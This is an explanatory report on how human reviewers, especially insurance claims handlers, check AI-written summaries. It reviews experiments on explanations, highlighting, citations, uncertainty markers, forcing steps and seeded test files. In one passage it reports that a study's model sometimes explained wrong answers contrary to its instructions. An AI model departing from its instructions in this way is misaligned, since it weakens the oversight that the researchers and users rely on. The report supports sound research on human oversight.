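| Average time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the two above them if exactly 30% of answers were wrong. In that case, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 times the difference between the share of wrong answers caught and the share missed.

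People with the explanation caught about half as many wrong answers as the others, a highly significant difference. Even the 40% figure may overstate how well people do with the explanation, because the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, contrary to its instructions. Overall accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so an office that looked only at these and at speed would choose the explanation.

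Reviewers took over a quarter less time with the passages than with the whole article and caught seven percentage points more of the wrong answers. However, they also rejected more of the right answers. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.9 with passages and 2.0 with the article, so the passages seem to have made people more willing to flag answers without making them better at telling right from wrong.

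The accuracy figures would be even more misleading in an office where errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 extracted details are wrong and people behave as they did here. Reviewers with explanations would be 97.5% accurate and catch four of the 10 errors. Those with the whole article would be 91% accurate and catch seven, and those with passages would be 84% accurate and catch eight.

Two features of the design limit how far the experiment's results apply to claims handlers. People with passages or explanations could not open the article, so some of them could not have discovered an error, and accepting it was not strictly over-reliance. The analysis also left out articles for which people had barely used the supporting information, so the catch rates may not apply to busy handlers who don't look at it.

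Complex answers were harder to check. For a single place or technology, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. For lists and summaries, such as an article's main finding, people shown the whole article were significantly more accurate than people shown the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people shown passages, but not significantly (p = 0.08). Irons and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. The result makes sense, though, because three paragraphs may be enough to establish the date of a leak, but checking whether "the damage is consistent with the storm" requires the whole surveyor's report.

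### Highlights

Highlighting looks like a safer kind of help because it adds no new argument. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (*HoT*, 2025) tested a method in which a language model colours the key facts in a question and uses the same colours for those facts in its answer. They asked 63 students to judge 10 answers each to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Each student saw either highlighted or unhighlighted answers, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong.

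| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers recognised | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |

Highlights made people about a quarter faster and more inclined to accept answers, whether right or wrong. If the groups were of similar size, the 17-point drop in errors caught is about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point gain on right answers is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

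The paper's introduction lists better accuracy among the benefits of highlighting. On these averages, highlighting improves overall accuracy only when fewer than about 25% of the AI's answers are wrong, because the small gain on many right answers then outweighs the large loss on a few wrong ones. Most AI systems in use would meet that condition. But an insurer employs a reviewer to find the wrong answers, and highlighting made people worse at finding them.

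The model that wrote the answer also highlighted the facts it had used, which may have drawn attention away from those it had left out. In the storm claim, similar software would highlight the surveyor's finding that the damage was consistent with the storm, but not the next sentence, about the slope he could not reach.

### The dispute over explanations

Before chatbots became common, researchers disagreed about whether explanations help people who work with AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as its users. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

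Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reached a more hopeful conclusion: explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected over-reliance. The paper proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against the effort of relying on the AI, much as in the cost-of-checking rule used earlier.

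The two results are compatible if some explanations make the AI's answer easier to check than others do. A mistake in a line drawn through a maze can be easy to spot, because anyone can see the line cross a wall. A paragraph arguing that a study took place in Alberta gives the reader a reason to agree but no easy way to find out that it took place in Scotland. The explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues were mostly of the second kind, and they had the effect that Bansal and colleagues would predict.

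In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations when the evidence was easy to reach. Each of 208 crowdworkers saw eight factual claims with an AI verdict on each, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two source passages were one click away in the same window. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got neither.

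People accepted wrong verdicts 39% of the time when shown an explanation of the verdict, 32% when shown an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% when shown no explanation. These differences were not significant. With about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts per person, the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but was unlikely to miss an effect as large as the one in the previous experiment.

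Easy access to the evidence may have prevented the harm. In this study, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people were given links to outside sources and opened any of them only 22–28% of the time. Explanations still reduced reading. In the group without them, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them.

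This supports part of each side's argument. When checking took little effort, explanations did not noticeably increase over-reliance, which fits Vasconcelos's account, but they did not reduce it either. The comparison is also between two experiments with different tasks, and none of the experiments described here varied only access to the source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes Warren's experiment, still describes the earlier findings as conflicting.

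### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations have a better record than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for statements about data. Citations that opened the steps of the analysis in a small window made wrong statements seem less accurate than program code or no explanation did. They also made right statements seem more accurate than no explanation did.

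A citation can mislead when the cited passage appears to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer.

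In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge support separately from correctness. Every physician saw citations, so the study also cannot show whether hiding them would have been safer. Still, it is easy to imagine the same mistake in claims work, where a link to the policy clause covering storm damage could seem to support payment even though an exclusion for worn tiles appears three pages later.

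### Uncertainty markers

An uncertainty marker is a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" or a colour on doubtful words that shows the reader the AI may be wrong. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier laboratory studies of such markers. One found that uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance on the AI, and another found that marking the AI's confidence helped people catch errors. In the third, marking individual words reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably make them better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

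In Warren's experiment, participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. The stated certainty influenced them even though it could not help them decide which verdicts to trust, because the researchers had balanced right and wrong verdicts across both levels. Explaining the uncertainty in words did not significantly help, and some participants found the explanations confusing.

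Before showing handlers its system's confidence, an insurer should therefore test whether that confidence is lower when the output is wrong. Even a well-calibrated marker covers only some faults. The software can read the total on a forged invoice correctly and with near-certain confidence, so the marker would not flag the forgery. A marker also cannot flag a missing fact, because there are no words to mark. Handlers might also trust unmarked sentences too much, as readers did with untagged headlines, though that is a guess.

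### Finding what a summary left out

Passages and citations are tied to what the summary says, so they do little to expose what it omits. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested ways of arranging the source documents on a large screen. The 18 participants checked summaries of three collections of 60 news articles. One layout placed articles according to the part of the summary they related to, and another put articles on similar topics close together. The third was a plain list, as is usual in commercial tools that show sources and citations.

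Participants completed ten tasks with each layout. They got an average of 6.33 right with the list and 8.61 with each of the other two layouts. They took 12.3 minutes with the list, 10.7 with the layout by topic and 8.2 with the layout by summary.

More than half of the gain came from two tasks: identifying the topics in the collection and estimating how many articles covered one of them. People did 17 points better at finding the statement that the sources contradicted when they used the layout by topic, but the overall test across the three layouts was not significant. They did not improve significantly at finding the statement that had no evidence. When people chose the articles relevant to a given sentence, the layout by summary raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

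All three versions, including the list, linked each statement to its evidence and labelled it as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, so the new layouts could add little on those tasks. Because everyone had these links, the comparison can't show whether links to evidence help.

Each collection mixed two unrelated subjects, such as crime and sport, so a neglected subject formed a visible cluster in the layouts. The layouts may be less useful to a handler looking for omissions in the storm claim. The omitted October quote for missing tiles is about the same roof as everything else, so it would probably appear among the documents that the summary had used.

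PaperTrail comes closer to showing the reader what is missing. It splits research papers and a chatbot's answer into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims lack support and which of the papers' claims the answer omitted. In the experiment, 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, questioning the chatbot as they worked. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source citations for the other.

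Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale). But they changed the draft almost as much, with a similarity score of 0.75 against 0.73, where 1 means no changes. They also rated PaperTrail as harder to use.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that participants lacked the time and energy to act on their doubts. A simpler possible reason is that the warnings applied to the chatbot's answers, not to the draft. The similarity score also measures how many words changed rather than how many errors were removed, so correcting one vital figure would hardly affect it. The study gives reason to doubt that warnings alone change behaviour, but it does not measure whether people catch omissions.

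### A screen for claims handlers

These results suggest a claims screen with four features, though only one has much direct evidence. None of the experiments used claims handlers.

The best-supported feature is a link from each sentence of the summary to its source passage. The passage should open beside the summary, because people seem to read evidence in the same window far more often than evidence behind an outside link. It should include the surrounding sentences, so that the handler sees that the surveyor could not reach the north slope. The full report should be one more click away, for sentences that draw on several pages. These last two recommendations are inferences from the results on complex answers and misleading citations. If the screen also offers an AI explanation, the handler should have access to both the explanation and the source.

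The benefit of showing *the original photograph beside its description* is an inference. By the earlier calculation, a handler who examined the photograph in every claim would catch 64% of edited photographs, compared with 16% if she examined only a quarter of them. The real gain would probably be smaller, because reading "missing tiles on the rear slope" would lead her to expect that damage. A thumbnail would help even less, since it might hide the repeated row of tiles. The display can allow her to judge the photograph before she reads the description, but asking her to do so is a matter of working procedure.

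The only work related to a *list of the documents that the summary did not use* is PaperTrail, which is only distantly related and did not measure how many omissions reviewers caught. The list has a practical advantage over PaperTrail, because software can record which documents it used without judging which facts matter. Suppose the summary of the storm claim used 15 of the 40 documents. A handler who opened five of the remaining 25 at random would have a one-in-five chance of finding the October quote, compared with one in eight if she chose from all 40. If the list identified the document as "roofer's quote, 14 October", she could go straight to it, but a filename like "scan_0047.pdf" would not help her. The list would also not reveal omissions from documents that the summary did use, such as the neighbour mentioned in the police report.

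Experiments have partly tested showing provenance as "present", "absent" or "invalid". When Feng and colleagues marked records as "invalid" without explanation, people lost faith in true claims as well as false ones. No experiment described here tested all three states on a claims screen, so the following advice on wording is inference. "Present" should come with the main entry in the record, such as "edited with AI, 9 March", because the word alone sounds like approval. "Invalid" should come with the cause, if the software can identify it, so that an expired certificate does not look like tampering. The screen also needs a fourth state, "not checked", because otherwise a handler will assume that "absent" means a check was done and found no provenance.

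Adding all four at once could fail to help reviewers find errors, since even NASA's researchers found PaperTrail's extra detail harder to use. A sensible first version would keep the photograph and the selected passage in view, and show the unused documents and the provenance record as one line each until the handler opens them.

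## Which working procedures make reviewers check?

A claims office could require the handler in the roof claim to examine the photograph and write down what she sees before the software shows her its description. Researchers call a step like this a *cognitive forcing function* because it interrupts mental shortcuts at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

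### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps on 199 crowdworkers. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a swap and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the recommendation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

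| When the AI was wrong | Advice shown at once | Advice after a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |

Wrong advice shown immediately lowered people's performance by 41 percentage points, and the forcing steps reduced that loss by 19 points. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding before seeing the advice works better than a simple pause.

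Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one. The averages suggest that forcing made people about five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right, though the researchers did not test that difference. People also found the forced versions more complex. Those who trusted and liked the system less tended to do better when it was wrong, so an office that chooses procedures by staff preference may choose badly.

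Reading all sixty pages of a file before the summary would cancel the time the summary saves. A shorter procedure would require only two or three observations from the most important documents. A handler who had to type in the date on the roofer's invoice would have seen "6 March", two days before the storm. This procedure could easily become a formality, with handlers typing "roof damage" beside every photograph, and none of these studies tested it.

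The forcing step can also come after the AI has produced something. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. Questions about what would happen if a key step changed were less effective, although participants thought them more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues warn that combining the two types of question may be ineffective or even harmful.

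In the storm claim, the question "What does this draft take for granted?" might lead a handler to realise that the draft assumes the roof was sound before January. She would then have a reason to look for something like the October quote.

### Warnings, training and feedback

Telling people to check is easy but has a poor record. The students in the prescribing experiment followed false alerts even though they had been told to double-check every time. The introductory video, their first experience of the system, had shown the alerts working correctly. Lyell and colleagues note that efforts to get people to verify alerts have had limited success. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

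Training could instead let handlers experience the system's failures. A handler might review ten summaries, three of them wrong, and then see which errors she had missed. The cost-of-checking rule suggests why this could work. Without such training, a 12-minute check was barely worthwhile after 23 correct summaries in a row. If she counts the ten training summaries as part of her experience, checking remains worthwhile through 88 correct summaries. The effect still wears off, and it would be weaker if she suspected that the trainer had picked unusually bad examples. None of the studies here tested this kind of training, so the estimate rests on the rule alone.

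Another approach is to teach people what normal material looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports better sensitivity among novices who had learned to recognise harmless items, so that anything else would stand out. Claims handlers could similarly spend a morning studying genuine invoices from roofers. They would not need to have seen a particular kind of forgery before to notice it.

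Showing people where they have already looked has mostly failed to improve their searching. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, marked the areas of an image that a person had already searched, to draw attention to the rest. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* covers six experiments. Only one showed a benefit, and a near-exact repeat of it showed none. Software that reminds an insurer's handlers which pages they haven't opened therefore probably won't help much.

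### Accountability and time

In an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The small accuracy bonus that Beck and colleagues offered, by contrast, made no consistent difference. A claims office could hold handlers accountable by having a supervisor pick two of each handler's decisions every week, including a payment that nobody questioned, and ask the handler to justify them from the documents.

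The kinds of mistakes a handler must account for affect how she reviews claims. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people shift their threshold to avoid mistakes when someone is watching. If a supervisor asks only about missed fraud, the handler's safest course is to flag more claims, including honest ones. The weekly discussion should therefore also cover claims that she wrongly held up.

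Accountability for accuracy also means little if the handler's targets reward speed, as the asylum caseworkers complained theirs did. Suppose a handler works eight hours a day and has a target of 24 files, or 20 minutes each. If every file needs an extra five-minute check, a realistic target is 19. If the office keeps the target at 24, it is in effect telling her to skip the check on most files.

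Extra time is probably necessary for careful checking, but it isn't enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets in images. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not raise detection. Waiting seemed to help in the meals experiment, perhaps because the 30-second wait came before the advice, when people could use it to form their own view.

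According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport security officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. An insurer would have even less basis for choosing such a limit.

### A second reader, and files without a summary

A second reader can help an office catch more edited photographs, but the office may also investigate more genuine ones. People in the earlier test recognised 64% of edited photographs and wrongly flagged 28% of genuine ones. If two such readers judged independently, and the office investigated whenever either was suspicious, it would catch 87% of the edited photographs but also investigate nearly half of the genuine ones. If it investigated only when both were suspicious, it would wrongly flag 8% of the genuine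 photographs and catch 41% of the edited ones.

These gains depend on the readers working independently. Two people who read the same summary will both miss the October quote, and a second reader who sees the first one's approval may assume that the work is done. Wolfe and colleagues also tried having pairs search together, but this did not raise detection. The second reader should start from the documents and record a verdict before seeing the first reader's. This roughly doubles the labour, so an insurer might reserve it for large payments and refusals.

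Having handlers read a random sample of files without a summary would keep them in practice and provide the baseline that many of the experiments described earlier lacked. Reading 100 of the insurer's 10,000 claims this way, at two hours each, would take 200 hours. On average only one of those claims would contain manipulated material, so the insurer would learn almost nothing about forgery. It could find omissions, however, if handlers listed the facts that mattered and then compared their list with the summary the system would have supplied.

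The main risk is that managers will abandon these slow files whenever a backlog builds up. Handlers may also read them with unusual care because they know the files are part of a check, which would bias the comparison against the summaries.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports routinely use *threat image projection* to check whether security officers are still looking. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When officers see something suspicious, they press a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the inserted image. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. The machine also displays a message when an officer misses an inserted threat.

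The system measures the hit rate, the share of planted items that an officer finds. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted items seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. To find out how many items it takes to tell good officers from poor ones, they first measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 planted items per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a result has consequences for an individual, and reaching that took an average of 214 items per officer.

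They then compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found the items in 79% of the tests. The odds of success rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in an officer's hit rate, enough to raise detection from 79% to about 85%. The scores therefore give some indication of real performance, but hit rates were higher on planted items than in the covert tests, so an officer who finds 90% of planted items will probably find a smaller share of real ones.

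It is much less clear whether the planted items improve detection. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues had no comparison group working without the system. They also could not separate better searching from growing familiarity with the images. There is some reason to expect an improvement, since *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people inspect fewer objects when targets are rare. In Wolfe's experiments, the only remedy that raised detection was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

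The evidence therefore best supports using planted items to measure detection. An insurer that adopts them should not count on them to improve it.

### Planting faults among real claims

A claims office could do something similar with seeded test cases, which are files with a known fault placed among real work. It would start with closed claims that investigators had confirmed as honest, change the identifying details, and plant one fault in each:

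- *Manipulated item:* staff raise the total on an invoice before the AI system reads it.
- *False statement:* staff leave the documents alone and change a date in the finished summary.
- *Omission:* staff delete the sentence about the neighbour who saw the dent earlier.
- *Wrong or missing label:* staff mark a picture from a sales website as "taken by claimant at scene", or remove the label from an AI-generated one.

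Handlers would know that the office plants cases, but not which ones. The software would have to stop each planted case after the handler's decision, before any payment or refusal went out. It would also have to keep the invented claimant out of fraud registers and intercept calls to the invented roofer. For asylum work, the office should use wholly invented claimants so that a software fault could never affect a real person's case.

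The handler should get feedback straight after missing a planted fault, which ordinary work almost never provides. If she missed a false date, the screen could show the summary's sentence beside the line in the police report that contradicts it. When she correctly flags a planted fault, she should review the original file again, as airport officers do with the bag, because it may also contain a real fault.

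Seeding might also make handlers more willing to flag claims, since faults would be less rare. If 1% of real claims are manipulated and 3% of the workload is seeded, handlers see a fault in about 4% of files. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, the best-threshold formula used earlier predicts that the catch rate would rise from 10% to 28%, and false flags from about 0.05% of honest claims to 0.5%. These predictions assume an ideal reviewer who can't tell the tests from real claims.

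### What fifty test cases can show

Suppose a team catches 40 of 50 seeded files. Its catch rate in the test is 80%, but luck affects any sample of 50. The Wilson interval gives a range of true catch rates that fit the result:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Seeded files caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
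|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76% to 83% |

With five cases, the team might be excellent or might miss more than half of all faults. Even a team that caught all five could have a true catch rate of 57%. The formula also assumes independent cases, so the real uncertainty is greater if only three handlers reviewed all 50.

Changes over time are even harder to detect. If the team catches 40 of 50 seeded cases this year and 35 of 50 after a software update, the ten-point fall could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 80% to 70%, the office would need about 290 seeded cases before the update and 290 after it.

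A single total can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose ten of the 50 cases were omissions, and the team caught three of those and 37 of the other 40, or 80% overall. The interval would be 11% to 60% for omissions and 80% to 97% for everything else. Despite the small sample, this would be good evidence of a problem with omissions. The office should therefore report each kind of fault separately.

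A test that uses seeded files must also count false flags, because a handler can catch every seeded file by flagging everything. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that cabin-baggage officers raised the alarm on 0% to 19% of bags with no planted item. A few of those alarms may have been for real threats, which the system did not separate from mistakes. For hold baggage, where officers don't see the passengers, the system also showed known harmless bags, so it could measure false alarms properly.

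Claims handlers work mostly from files, so an insurer can copy the hold-baggage method and plant clean test files as well as faulty ones. Suppose two teams each receive 50 clean files and 50 faulty ones.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty files caught | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Clean files wrongly flagged | 3 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Manipulated claims caught, of 100 | 80 | 90 |
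| Honest claims flagged, of 9,900 | 594 | 3,960 |

Team B has the higher catch rate. But if each team behaved the same way on 10,000 real claims, Team B would catch ten more manipulated claims and delay 3,366 more honest ones.

### Delay, test-spotting and blame

These checks could delay payments to honest claimants. The seeded files would add little delay, since 300 faulty and 300 clean files a year at 20 minutes each would take an insurer 200 hours, or 1.2 minutes for each of its 10,000 claims. False flags are a much bigger problem, because even Team A would hold up 594 honest claimants. An insurer could set a deadline for resolving each flag and pay any undisputed part of the claim in the meantime. It should also be willing to drop a procedure that adds many false flags for a few extra catches.

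The second worry is that handlers will learn to recognise the tests, as airport officers do. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images with planted items and judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The officers judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the item was projected onto loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% when it was projected into a bag. Officers who learn to look for these oddities can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

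Handlers could recognise a seeded claim by a policy number with no payment history or a roofer with no online presence, so building a complete file is safer than adding a fault to a half-finished one. The office can ask experienced handlers to guess which files are tests, and discard any they identify too easily. It should also replace cases regularly, as the airport that Buser and colleagues studied did with at least a tenth of its images each year. An occasional covert test, in which a colleague submits a doctored claim through the public website, would show whether results on the seeded files reflect how handlers review real claims.

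Staff have good reason to fear blame. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores, and an insurer could use a missed test to hold a handler responsible for a bad summary. But individual handlers see too few seeded files to be judged this way. If seeded files make up 3% of her work, a handler who decides 15 claims a day sees about 54 of them in six months (120 working days). If claims tests were as informative as baggage images, she would need about two years to reach the 214 required for a reliability of 0.8, and by then the software would probably have changed several times.

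Team results are available much sooner than individual ones and are more useful for finding the cause of misses. If nearly every handler misses the same omission, the cause is probably the summary, the screen or the time allowance. Extra training may help a handler who misses what her colleagues catch. Some planted faults will turn out to be undetectable from the file, and the office should not count those as misses. Handlers will believe the tests are fair only if managers publish what they changed in the system as a result and keep individual scores out of decisions about pay and discipline.
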